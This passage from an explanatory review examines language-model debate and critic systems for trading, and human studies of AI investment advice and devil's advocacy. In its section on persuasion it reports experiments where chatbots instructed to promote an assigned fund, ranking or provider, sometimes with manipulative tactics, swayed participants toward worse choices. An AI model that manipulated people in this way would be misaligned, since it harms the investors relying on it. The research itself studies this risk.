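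RAPTOR, the system by Almon and colleagues that ends its debates after two or three rounds, returned 13.4 percent from January to August 2025, compared with 10.1 percent for the S&P 500. Its Sharpe ratio was 1.0, but the standard error over such a short period is about 1.2. The debates had only limited influence on the portfolio. A verdict of "buy" counts as an expected return of 2 percent a year and "sell" as −2 percent, and an optimizer blends these figures with the returns implied by the market's weights. In one example, changing the verdict on a company from "buy" to "hold" cut its share of the portfolio from 11.2 to 8.7 percent.

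Almon and colleagues also write in one part of the paper that the models debated mainly on the first day of the test, and in another that they debated every trading day. They left tests of the system's separate parts to future work.

### Commit, challenge and revise

ACE-Trader runs up to three steps each trading day. The generator commits to a plan, and the critic either challenges an assumption behind it or passes. After a challenge, the generator revises the plan or gives more evidence for keeping it. The system later scores the critic's warning as a hit or a false alarm.

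On 17 June 2026, for example, the generator proposed putting another 2 percent of the portfolio into Amazon shares and selling some JPMorgan and ExxonMobil shares. It chose Amazon because the stock's relative strength index was 23, a sign that the price had fallen unusually fast and might rebound. The critic replied that a low index does not show that a decline is over. Amazon had lost 8.4 percent in 20 trading days and was 6.6 percent below its average price for that period. The critic predicted that the shares would lose more than 3 percent over the next five trading days. The generator cancelled the purchase but kept the Amazon shares it already held and went ahead with the two sales.

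Amazon fell 4.4 percent, so the warning was a hit. Starting from the same portfolio, the original plan would have lost 0.015 percent, while the revised plan earned 0.075 percent, a difference of 0.089 percentage points. Almost all of the difference came from avoiding the purchase, since a 4.42 percent loss on 2 percent of the portfolio lowers its total value by 0.088 percent. On a $10 million portfolio, the critic's objection was worth about $8,900.

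The objection was reasonable, but one hit is weak evidence that the critic can forecast. If Amazon's volatility is about 30 percent a year, its shares will lose more than 3 percent in five trading days about one time in four by chance, so a critic that issued this warning every week would often be right. A useful score would compare the critic's hit rate with that baseline. Zhou and colleagues give two worked cases but no overall count of hits and false alarms.

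In the other case, on 5 January, the critic raised a false alarm. It predicted that shares in Caterpillar, the machinery maker, would fall by at least 2.5 percent by the next day's close. The generator kept the shares, citing their recent 3 percent rise and an earlier false alarm about another company. Caterpillar rose 1.1 percent. Letting the generator overrule the critic worked well here, but it also leaves the fund with no protection from a bad plan except the generator's own judgement.

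ACE-Trader learns from such cases without changing either model's weights. After each trade, it stores a record of the proposal, the objection, the response and the outcome. Six small neural networks, three for the generator and three for the critic, then choose which past record each model reads next. To train these networks, the system also makes a plan without any memories and checks whether it earned more than the plan made with them. The networks learn from at most the last five days of such comparisons, which is very little data for telling whether a memory helped or the plan earned more by chance.

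### Testing ACE-Trader's result

Zhou and colleagues tested the system from January to June 2026, after the documented end of the models' training data, so the models had probably not memorized the outcomes. Most such tests lack this advantage. The researchers deducted a cost of 0.05 percent of the amount traded.

| | Return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown | Average daily trading, as a share of the portfolio |
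|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE-Trader | 12.4% | 2.02 | 5.2% | 15% |
| Holding the 33 stocks, bought in equal amounts | 8.7% | 1.38 | 5.3% | 0% |
| Holding the Nasdaq index | 12.8% | 1.34 | 12.8% | 0% |
| Best of the 22 other active methods | 9.6% | 1.07 | 15.1% | 82% |
| TradingAgents | −9.4% | −0.77 | 19.9% | 134% |
| ACE-Trader's underlying model, asked directly for trades | −19.7% | −1.39 | 25.1% | 129% |

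The most important comparison for ACE-Trader is with holding the 33 stocks, because 15 of the 22 active methods it beat lost money and only one earned more than holding. ACE-Trader had a Sharpe ratio of 2.02, compared with 1.38 for holding, but the standard error of a Sharpe ratio over half a year is about 1.4, more than twice that gap. Its return was 3.8 percentage points higher, which is about one standard error if the two portfolios had a correlation of 0.9. Zhou and colleagues also set the risk-free rate to zero. With a rate of 4 percent, ACE-Trader's Sharpe ratio would be about 1.7.

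Part of ACE-Trader's lead over the other agents comes from trading less. TradingAgents traded 134 percent of its portfolio a day, counting both purchases and sales, which would have cost about 8 percent of the portfolio's value over 122 days (1.34 × 0.05 percent × 122). ACE-Trader would have paid about 1 percent, and the difference accounts for roughly 7 of the 22 points between them. Zhou and colleagues also kept TradingAgents' default models but used a newer one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, for their own system.

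None of these comparisons isolates the critic's effect. Zhou and colleagues tested four reduced versions of ACE-Trader, but all of them kept the full cycle of commitment, challenge and revision. The version without learned memory selection or linked records returned 5.5 percent, less than holding the stocks. Learned selection raised the return to 6.9 percent when only the generator had it, 8.6 percent when only the critic had it, and 10.1 percent when both did. Also linking the two models' records raised it to 12.4 percent.

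The gain from giving the critic better-chosen memories comes closest to showing that its objections affect returns. But the gain is only 3 percentage points, and the standard error of such a difference would be about 4.5 points, again assuming a correlation of 0.9. Returns rose steadily across the five versions, but all five traded the same stocks in the same six months, so one lucky stretch could have helped several of them.

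The improvement over the model asked directly for trades is much larger, about 25 points even for the simplest version. It cannot be credited to the critic either, because that version also had tools, access to past records and different rules for sizing each position.

The return also depended on the memory system's settings. It was highest when two parameters were at 0.8, the values used for the headline result, and dropped sharply when one of them rose to 1.0. Zhou and colleagues say they chose the values using data from 2021 to 2023. Even so, a manager would want the system tested in another period before trusting a result that sensitive.

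### Scoring arguments and comparing them with returns

In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026) asked whether better reasoning leads to better portfolios. They built 35 scenarios, each pairing one quarter between 2021 and 2025 with a list of 3 to 35 stocks. Models with different roles, such as specialists in the economy or in price patterns, received a memo on interest rates, prices, company filings and news. Each proposed a portfolio, criticised the others' and revised its own. The system then held the final portfolio for the quarter.

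A stronger model, GPT-5, scored each revised argument from 0 to 1 on four scales. It had instructions to ignore profits, prediction accuracy and agreement with other agents, so the scores concern only argument quality. GPT-5 first counted errors, which limited how high it could set each score. For example, one contradiction capped the logic score at 0.70, and four or more errors of one kind typically capped a score at 0.40. An agent's score is the average across the four scales, and the run's score is the average across agents.

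| Scale | Basic prompts | Detailed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence: the cited facts support the claims | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Causes: the argument supports its claims about cause and effect | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Alternatives: the agent answers criticism and considers other explanations | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Logic: the claims are consistent and the portfolio follows from them | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Across 210 runs, the reasoning score had a correlation of 0.07 with the Sharpe ratio and 0.03 with total return, neither significantly different from zero. The scores account for about 0.5 percent of the variation in Sharpe ratios. Huang and colleagues also compared pairs of runs on the same scenario, which removes most of the effect of a good or bad quarter. The run with the higher reasoning score did no better, with correlations of −0.02 for the Sharpe ratio and 0.01 for return.

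Detailed prompts raised the average reasoning score from about 0.72 to 0.84 but did not consistently raise returns. These prompts asked for numbered claims, cited evidence and an explanation of what would prove each claim wrong. In a comparison over the 35 scenarios that averaged three agents' proposals without debate, returns were 4.2 percent a quarter with the basic prompts, 4.6 percent with an intermediate set and 4.1 percent with the most detailed set.

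The rise in scores should also be discounted somewhat. The detailed prompts and the scorer's instructions used much the same criteria, so the models were partly learning what would score well. Most of the gain came from the evidence score, while the logic score fell slightly. The change of prompt may also have coincided with a change of model. In the paper's summary of its experiments, the only batch that averaged about 0.72 ran on GPT-4o mini, and the others ran on the newer GPT-5 mini.

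### How much the weak correlation shows

The 210 runs contained hardly any badly argued cases. Their scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.88, with a standard deviation of only 0.02, so comparing them is a weak test of whether better arguments help.

Huang and colleagues fitted a regression of the Sharpe ratio on the reasoning score. Assuming a linear relationship, it implies that raising the score by 0.12, as the detailed prompts did, would raise the Sharpe ratio by 0.64. The 95 percent interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.8, so this analysis cannot exclude a very large benefit. The paired runs are more informative. Their interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.3 makes a large benefit unlikely, but it does not exclude a gain of 0.2, which a manager would still welcome.

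The 210 runs also provide less evidence than 210 independent runs would, because each of the 35 scenarios appears six times and several scenarios cover the same quarter as another. The scores are noisy too, and two runs on the same scenario differed in score by about as much as two runs picked at random. This could mean that the quality of the models' reasoning varied from one run to the next, or that GPT-5 scored similar arguments differently, in which case the random errors would hide a real link.

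Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the quarters probably fall within the models' training data. A model that remembers which shares rose can choose well even when its arguments are bad, which would also weaken the correlation.

Huang and colleagues directly tested whether improving an argument improves the portfolio. When an agent's score for causal reasoning fell below 0.8, the system prompted it to revise again. The scores improved, but the Sharpe ratio fell by 0.09, a drop that could be due to chance, so the test gives no sign that the extra reasoning helped the portfolio. The test is a useful addition to the correlations because it does not depend on the natural spread of scores.

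### Why better arguments did not earn more

Huang and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that their scores measure whether an argument is coherent, not whether its conclusion is true. The detailed prompts improved the agents' arguments, but not necessarily their predictions. Some conclusions are also easier to defend than others. Keeping money in cash is hard to argue against, but it rarely earns the highest return.

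Their second explanation is that the agents used only public information, which other investors have already used to set prices. A model may correctly explain why a company will grow, but if the share price already reflects that growth, buying the shares brings no advantage. If this is the main reason, better debate about the same filings and news will not help much.

The third is that good reasoning could do little to improve results in the simulation. The agents chose shares once a quarter and paid no trading costs, so they could not gain from deciding when or how to trade. Portfolios holding similar shares earn similar returns over a quarter, whatever the reasons for choosing those shares.

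The second and third explanations apply much less to a critic reviewing a backtest. The critic can correctly object that a backtest leaves out trading costs by checking the file, without having to predict prices better than other investors do. The Stanford results are therefore evidence about arguments over which shares will rise, and do not show how well a critic can detect a faulty strategy.

Another of their findings suggests a simpler reason, which is that a good argument cannot improve a portfolio if the agents don't act on it. In 10 of the 17 runs that combined models from two companies, the portfolio did not match the agents' own coherent reasoning. This was the most common failure. The manager could guard against it by checking that each position in a proposal follows from a stated reason.

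### Comparison with equal weighting

The debate portfolios beat a portfolio with equal amounts of every stock in only 33 percent of 455 runs, 245 of which came from an experiment outside the 210. On average, the debate portfolios earned 1.3 percentage points less per quarter.

The figure does not cover every debate in the study. Most of the 210 runs used two agents, one specialising in the economy and the other in price patterns. In a separate set of debates, agents specialising in company value, risk and price patterns earned 4.5 percent a quarter. Equal weighting earned the same return in the tables for the 210 runs, and the S&P 500 figures suggest both sets of debates covered the same scenarios. The choice of roles may therefore have mattered more than the quality of the arguments, though Huang and colleagues did not set out to test this.

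They also conclude that debate helps limit losses. Their most striking figure is a maximum drawdown of 5.3 percent for a three-agent debate, compared with 9.7 percent for a single agent, but it comes from only three scenarios. Over all 35 scenarios, with a different set of prompts, the average drawdown was 8.9 percent after a round of debate, compared with 9.3 percent when the same agents' proposals were averaged. Debate also raised the share held in cash from 7.5 to 12.6 percent. Holding that much more cash would by itself have reduced the drawdown to about 8.8 percent, so a manager could get the same protection by investing slightly less.

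### Agents that adopt each other's views

Huang and colleagues regard convergence as the main failure of their debates. The agents started with different portfolios, which became more alike after they read the criticism. In a five-round debate among four agents, the share they wanted to hold in cash started between 10 and 50 percent and ended between 55 and 61 percent. Most of the disagreement disappeared at the first revision. Instructions to argue more forcefully had little effect, partly because the system adjusted them only after that revision.

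They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when portfolios are identical and grows as they differ. For two portfolios P and Q with average M, it is

½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum runs over the stocks. Suppose one agent wants 80 percent in the first of two stocks and the other wants 20 percent. The divergence is 0.28. If they move to 60 and 40 percent, it falls to 0.03, so about nine-tenths of the measured disagreement has gone, although each agent has changed only a fifth of its portfolio.

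In one experiment, when revision reduced the divergence to less than 80 percent of its earlier value, the system made the agents revise again and told them to change no more than 10 percent of their portfolios. The average Sharpe ratio rose from 0.50 to 0.64, a gain of 0.14 (95 percent interval 0.02 to 0.27). Milder instructions had no measurable effect.

The evidence for this rule is weak. With a third agent specialising in risk, the gain shrank to 0.04, which could easily be chance, even though the system intervened in 97 percent of the debates. Huang and colleagues also tested several interventions on several measures of performance without correcting for the number of tests, so this one may have appeared to work by chance. Even with the rule, the portfolios returned 2.6 percent a quarter, compared with 4.5 percent for equal weighting.

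The proposed mechanism is still plausible. Huang and colleagues base it on a standard result about averaging forecasts:

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average.

Suppose one agent forecasts a return of 2 percent, another forecasts 10 percent, and the true figure is 5 percent. Their average forecast, 6 percent, has a squared error of 1. The agents' squared errors, 9 and 25, average 17. Each forecast is 4 points from the average forecast, a squared distance of 16, so the formula also gives 17 − 16 = 1.

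Convergence does no harm if the agents move equally towards the middle. If they move to 5 and 7 percent, their average is still 6. Convergence does harm when the more accurate agent adopts the other's position. If both end at 10 percent, the squared error of the average rises from 1 to 25. Huang and colleagues observed a similar one-sided shift, in which the agent specialising in price patterns often adopted the economic specialist's position.

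The instructions can encourage this behaviour. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), each model proposes a portfolio of five assets, sees the others' proposals and is told to improve its own based on their opinions. A critic that only argues against proposals has no portfolio to abandon, but it may still withdraw a sound objection. The manager can save each model's first view and ask for a reason whenever the model changes it.

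### Debate compared with a plain average

Two more studies measured the same agents separately and after they had exchanged views. Neither used a judge, so they test discussion between models rather than debate before a judge.

In *Macro Economists in the Machine*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of GPT-4o mini the same seven economic indicators. They instructed the "hawk" to emphasise inflation and high interest rates, and the "dove" to emphasise jobs and growth. Each week for 124 weeks, the agents raised or lowered the weights of 15 funds, most of them tied to commodities. If the agents disagreed by more than a set amount, each reviewed the other's choices and could revise its own, and the software then averaged the two. All other trading rules were identical, so differences in performance came from the agents' choices.

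Pei and colleagues used three cryptocurrency specialists, which studied market prices, activity on the currencies' networks, and economic news and sentiment. The two specialists in each pair questioned each other and produced a joint portfolio.

| Pair of agents | Sharpe ratio of each alone | Sharpe ratio after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk and dove | 0.57 and 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Prices and network activity | 1.54 and 1.18 | 1.34 |
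| Prices and economic news | 1.54 and 0.83 | 1.10 |
| Network activity and economic news | 1.18 and 0.83 | 0.98 |

In all four cases the result lies between those of the two agents. Wang and colleagues found that the discussion's Sharpe ratio was only 0.001 above the average of the hawk's and the dove's. They concluded that discussion hedges against relying on the wrong agent but adds nothing more. That protection has some value, because nobody knew in advance which agent would do better. But averaging separate proposals gives the manager much the same protection and takes less computation. In the Stanford study, averaging three agents' original proposals gave a slightly higher Sharpe ratio (1.07) than letting them debate first (1.01).

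Pei and colleagues applied this lesson in their full system, which combines the individual portfolios with those from the paired exchanges and by default gives the individual ones 90 percent of the weight. The full system's Sharpe ratio was 1.51, slightly below that of the best single agent, but its maximum drawdown was 34 percent, compared with 48 percent for that agent. Without trading costs, its Sharpe ratio was well above the 1.14 of equal weighting. With a cost of 0.1 percent per trade, the gap narrowed, with ratios of 1.23 for the full system and 1.13 for equal weighting.

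### Measuring what a critic adds

A fund could test its critic more directly by comparing two plans for every decision, the generator's original and the one adopted after the critic's objection. ACE-Trader already compares them each time the generator responds to a challenge, and the total over six months would be better evidence about the critic than the comparison with 22 other systems.

Because many objections lead to buying less, the fund would also need a third plan that cuts the original purchases by the same total as the critic's version, spread evenly across them. If the critic's version did better than the original but no better than the third plan, the fund would learn that it had been investing too much, not that the critic could tell good trades from bad ones.

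If the critic's changes beat the evenly reduced plan 60 percent of the time, where chance would give 50, even this test would need about 200 independent decisions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A desk that makes several trades a day could collect them within a year, although trades made on the same day are rarely independent. A manager who approves one new strategy a month would need more than 16 years.

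## How people judge investments and challenge models

No published experiment appears to combine a trading strategy, a generator, a critic and a human judge. In the closest ones, people receive investment advice from a single model and often move towards that advice, even when it is wrong. Studies of organised dissent in companies suggest that having an opponent improves decisions, though most of these studies rated the decisions and did not measure their results.

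### A choice between two funds with a right answer

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) designed an investment choice that has a correct answer when people make it. Participants decided how much to pay into an index fund each period, then chose between two providers of the same fund. Each provider charged a commission β on every purchase and kept a share α of the final value. Someone who pays in x each period ends up with an amount proportional to (x − β)(1 − α), whatever the market does.

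Suppose one provider charges a flat $2 plus 6 percent of the remainder, and another charges a flat $6 plus 2 percent of the remainder. Someone who pays in $50 has $48 × 0.94 = $45.12 left after fees with the first provider and $44 × 0.98 = $43.12 with the second, so the first is better however the market performs. For someone who pays in $200, the second is better. The fees in the experiment also looked like a trade-off, although one provider was always better for a given amount.

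A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then promoted one of the providers, chosen at random. Compared with no advice, the share of participants who chose correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. With an adviser that is wrong half of the time, the share would therefore be about 3 points lower than with no adviser. The chatbot was just as influential when participants knew that it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice. Human advisers working for a commission also swayed people, but less.

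A critic could have supplied the short calculation that would have settled the question, but Greubel and colleagues did not test a second adviser arguing for the other provider. Their experiment shows how much harm an unopposed generator can do, but not how much of that harm a critic would prevent.

### Bull and bear cases with a persuasive adviser

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment in which people still followed an adviser after reading both sides of an argument. The researchers showed 240 US investors market data for three unnamed drug companies, with a case for and a case against investing in each. Participants ranked the companies, discussed them with GPT-5.4 for up to ten minutes, and ranked them again. The researchers had assigned the model's ranking in advance, rotating through all six possible orders, so it did not depend on the companies'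 merits.

After the conversation, 47.1 percent of participants changed their ranking, and only one of the 240 ended up further from the model's ranking than before. The experiment had no comparison group that ranked again without a conversation, so some people might have changed their minds on a second look anyway. But random changes would have gone both toward and away from the model's ranking.

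In half of the conversations, the model tied its arguments to the participant's life, such as their job, age, income and values, but used the same evidence about the companies as in the other half. Of the participants who heard these personalized arguments, 59.2 percent changed their ranking, compared with 35.0 percent of the others. They also said they felt more influenced, but they did not rate the model as more correct or trustworthy. Asking managers whether they trust the generator would therefore probably not reveal how much it sways them. A fund could reduce this risk by telling both models about the fund's needs but nothing about the manager.

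*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) compared persuasion by a chatbot with persuasion by written arguments. The nine Google DeepMind studies had 10,101 participants and covered finance, health and public policy. In the finance task, people split a hypothetical $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one. Some read cards with "bulls say" and "bears say" arguments that leaned towards one fund. Others discussed the choice with Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to push one fund.

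The model changed more people's preferred fund than the cards did, and more of the people who talked to it staked a small bonus on their allocation. On both measures, a version told to use manipulative tactics did no better than a version told not to deceive anyone. Even an honest generator may therefore have an advantage if the manager can question it but can only read a written list of the critic's objections. Letting the manager question both models would remove that difference in format.

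*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which advice from a model or another person did not change how people chose to split possible lottery winnings with a charity. Most of the 572 participants made this choice, and the rest served as the human advisers. Preferences about giving may be harder to shift than opinions about unfamiliar shares.

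### Whether reasons help people reject bad advice

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a short rationale on 400 South Korean employees who chose a pension portfolio from eleven products. Each then saw either an aggressive or a conservative portfolio from older OpenAI models and could revise their own. The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37 percent as much as the recommendations did. For example, if one recommendation had put 80 percent in risky products and the other 40 percent, the final portfolios would have differed by about 15 percentage points.

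Adding the rationale made no detectable difference to this figure. The advice changed how much risk people took, but did not detectably change their portfolios' Sharpe ratios. Most people kept part of their original plan. Of the 81 percent who revised, nearly all moved towards the recommendation, but on average only about halfway.

Explanations can make people more willing to follow good advice without helping them reject bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which tested advice based on several kinds of data, people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 percent of the time with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers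 when the response cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. A critic can help with both by citing the record that settles a claim and pointing out inconsistencies in the generator's account.

*Beyond Turing Test* (Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues, 2024), an older and much smaller experiment, links the persuasiveness of financial arguments to the accuracy of decisions. Five finance professionals and eight students predicted whether a company's shares would rise or fall over three trading days. They first read a neutral summary of the company's call with analysts, then a one-sided analysis by GPT-4 or a professional analyst. Accuracy fell from about 61 percent after the summary to about 45 percent after the analysis in both groups.

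The students found GPT-4's analyses more convincing than the analysts', giving them average scores of 4.1 and 3.2 out of 5. The professionals found the analysts' more convincing, scoring them 3.5 on average and GPT-4's 2.8. Each group also changed its predictions more often after reading the kind of text it found more convincing. Professional experience changed which arguments persuaded readers, but did not protect the accuracy of their predictions.

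The drop in accuracy is weak evidence, because three-day returns are mostly noise and the 75 cases were ones where a separate forecasting model had changed its prediction after reading the analysis. The professionals' ratings of how convincing a text was also agreed only weakly, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two managers reading the same debate might disagree about who argued better, before either considers whether the strategy will make money.

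Other studies also found a gap between the impression an adviser makes and the value of its advice. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), participants trusted a model with an extroverted manner more than a conscientious one, although the extroverted one gave worse advice. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives forecast a share price. Those who consulted ChatGPT were more optimistic and less accurate than those who talked with colleagues, though their forecasts might have been more accurate if the price had risen further.

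### Models that warn investors

Language models may still make good critics of investments. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026) compared seven models with 1,201 people on twelve investment offers, some of them fraudulent. The models warned of fraud better than the people did, although the researchers had suspected that models trained on human approval would hold back their warnings when an investor was already enthusiastic. Documents may already contain evidence of fraud or a faulty backtest, but they may contain no evidence that a sound-looking strategy will lose money next year.

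Giving the manager a general chatbot is probably not enough to ensure criticism. *The Double-Edged Mind* describes an experiment with 374 people making investment decisions. Access to a chatbot made participants more likely to enter the stock market and strengthened their tendency to look for confirmation. A critic instructed to find faults does not depend on the manager asking the right questions.

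One registered trial, *Chatbots as Idea Evaluation Sparring Partners*, would test this more directly. People would rate ideas, discuss them with a chatbot that acts as a critic, a supporter or a balanced debater, and then rate them again. The design would show whether a critic changes people's judgement more usefully than a supporter does, although the ideas are not trading strategies.

### Devil's advocates in business decisions

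Management researchers studied planned opposition long before language models existed. In devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup attacks a plan. In dialectical inquiry, a second subgroup builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. Researchers usually compare these methods with consensus, where the group talks until everyone accepts a plan, or with an expert's report that nobody formally opposes. A critic model that attacks a single trading strategy is a devil's advocate, while a debate between two models with rival strategies is closer to dialectical inquiry.

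Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared the three group methods in 1986. Judges rated the recommendations of groups that used either form of conflict above those of the consensus groups, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their decisions more readily. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) then compared each group's work with what its members had produced alone. Only the conflict groups did better than the average of their members. In the trading simulations, when models held discussions without a judge, the results were also close to the average of the separate agents.

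The evidence is less consistent when the alternative is an expert's report. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, an experiment in which people planned a strategy for a company described in a written case, begins by noting that earlier results conflicted. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis supported devil's advocacy over the expert approach more clearly than it supported dialectical inquiry. The comparison with an expert's report is the closest to the manager's situation, because a generator's proposal with no critic is an unopposed expert report.

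In these case studies, success usually meant a high rating for the written recommendation. Judges could assess whether a plan considered the important facts and stated its assumptions, but nobody carried the plan out, so a well-reasoned plan that would have failed could still score highly. The ratings measure something close to argument quality, and the results do not show that devil's advocates make companies more profitable.

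*The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two experiments in which students and experienced managers ran simulated companies in a business game. Dialectical inquiry left the companies better positioned for the long term than either devil's advocacy or consensus did. If this carried over to trading, a manager would benefit from seeing a rival strategy as well as objections to the first one. It may not carry over, because the game's designer decided which plans would succeed, and a fund has to find that out from the market.

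### Assigned and sincere dissent

A devil's advocate argues against a plan because someone assigned them the role. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in experiments published in 2001 that sincere dissenters stimulated more original thinking than devil's advocates did.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested a similar contrast with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members initially preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preference. The effect depended partly on confidence. The experiment measured how groups searched for information, so it does not show that groups with real disagreement made more profitable decisions.

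People assigned to play devil's advocate can argue weakly for points they don't believe, according to research reviewed in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). A model may not have this weakness, because it can produce detailed objections to almost anything. The same review describes an experiment in which a language model playing devil's advocate helped groups predict risks more accurately under some conditions.

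However, a manager may discount a critic's arguments if the critic is required to object, which is another reason to let it agree. The fund could also ask several different models for a verdict before any of them sees the others' answers. If one disagrees, it could present the case against the strategy. Nobody seems to have tested whether managers treat such disagreement as they would a colleague's.

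### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Someone at the fund will eventually review the manager's verdicts, usually knowing what the strategies earned. Baron and Hershey (1988) showed in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* that knowing the outcome distorts how people judge a decision, even when the outcome adds no relevant information.

In one of their experiments, 40 people read about a man who could take $200 or an 80 percent chance of $300. The gamble is worth $240 on average, and participants knew that he had no more information than they did. They rated the quality of his thinking on a scale from −30 to 30. The average rating was 7.5 when he gambled and won, and −6.5 when he gambled and lost.

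The outcome of the option the decision-maker turned down also affected the ratings. Raters gave the choice of a safe $200 an average of 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. A manager who rejects a strategy for good reasons can likewise look foolish if it later does well.

Another of the experiments used medical decisions and had only 20 participants. Seven of the eight participants the researchers asked said that outcomes should not count, but their ratings still showed the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 participants in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

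Because luck dominates a single year's returns, a committee with this bias would often blame managers for sound approvals. Managers might then approve only strategies that are easy to defend afterwards. To prevent this, the fund can have someone grade the manager's reasoning before seeing the returns.

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are a reasonable guide when the reviewer does not know what the decision-maker knew. A saved debate reduces the need to rely on outcomes, because it records the evidence the manager had and the objections the manager answered or ignored. Returns still help reviewers learn about the strategy, particularly when there are many similar decisions to compare.

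### Effective challenge at banks

Banks use statistical models to set prices, measure risk and decide who gets a loan. The US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, called for "effective challenge" of these models by informed and independent reviewers. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the regulators also withdrew several related documents, including an examiners' booklet on model risk.

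The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of effective challenge, which means reviewers need enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. Their work continues after approval, because a model can deteriorate as markets or customers change. If a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, the guidance suggests limiting its use or watching it more closely, much as a manager can accept a strategy at a smaller size.

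SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators describe as "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks still have to manage these systems under the general expectations for risk management, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. In July 2026, the regulators were still planning to ask for public comment on how banks use them, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an article from the consulting firm CRA.

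The generator and the critic would therefore fall outside the guidance even at a bank, but a strategy the generator writes might be covered. The guidance covers quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates, and excludes fixed rules that have no such theory behind them. A strategy that forecasts returns with a statistical model would probably be covered. The momentum rule in the worked debate is harder to classify because it is a fixed ranking rule but rests on a theory about how prices behave.

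The guidance does not bind an independent fund. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors do not criticize even these banks merely for departing from it. It is still a useful standard for judging what a critic model can and cannot do.

| Requirement | What a critic model can supply | What the fund has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Fast checks of code, data and costs | A test on backtests with known faults |
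| Independence | No career that depends on the strategy | A different underlying model from the generator's, and no reward for rejections as such |
| Standing | None of its own | A rule that delays funding until someone resolves each serious objection |

Standing is the easiest of these to overlook. If the manager is free to skip the critic's message, the critic can find a real error and change nothing. The manager should be able to overrule the critic, but only with a written reason, which a later reviewer can also grade. Using a different company's model as the critic helps make it independent, though it may still share some of the generator's blind spots.

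There is little evidence that effective challenge catches errors. The regulators attribute their revisions to supervisory experience, industry comments and advances in modelling, and give no figures for how many faults reviewers find or miss. They also say that "material model risk can remain" after rigorous validation. No published study appears to have measured the error rate of such reviews, so there is no human benchmark for a critic model to beat. Banks could create one by adding models with known faults to their reviewers' normal work and counting how many the reviewers catch.
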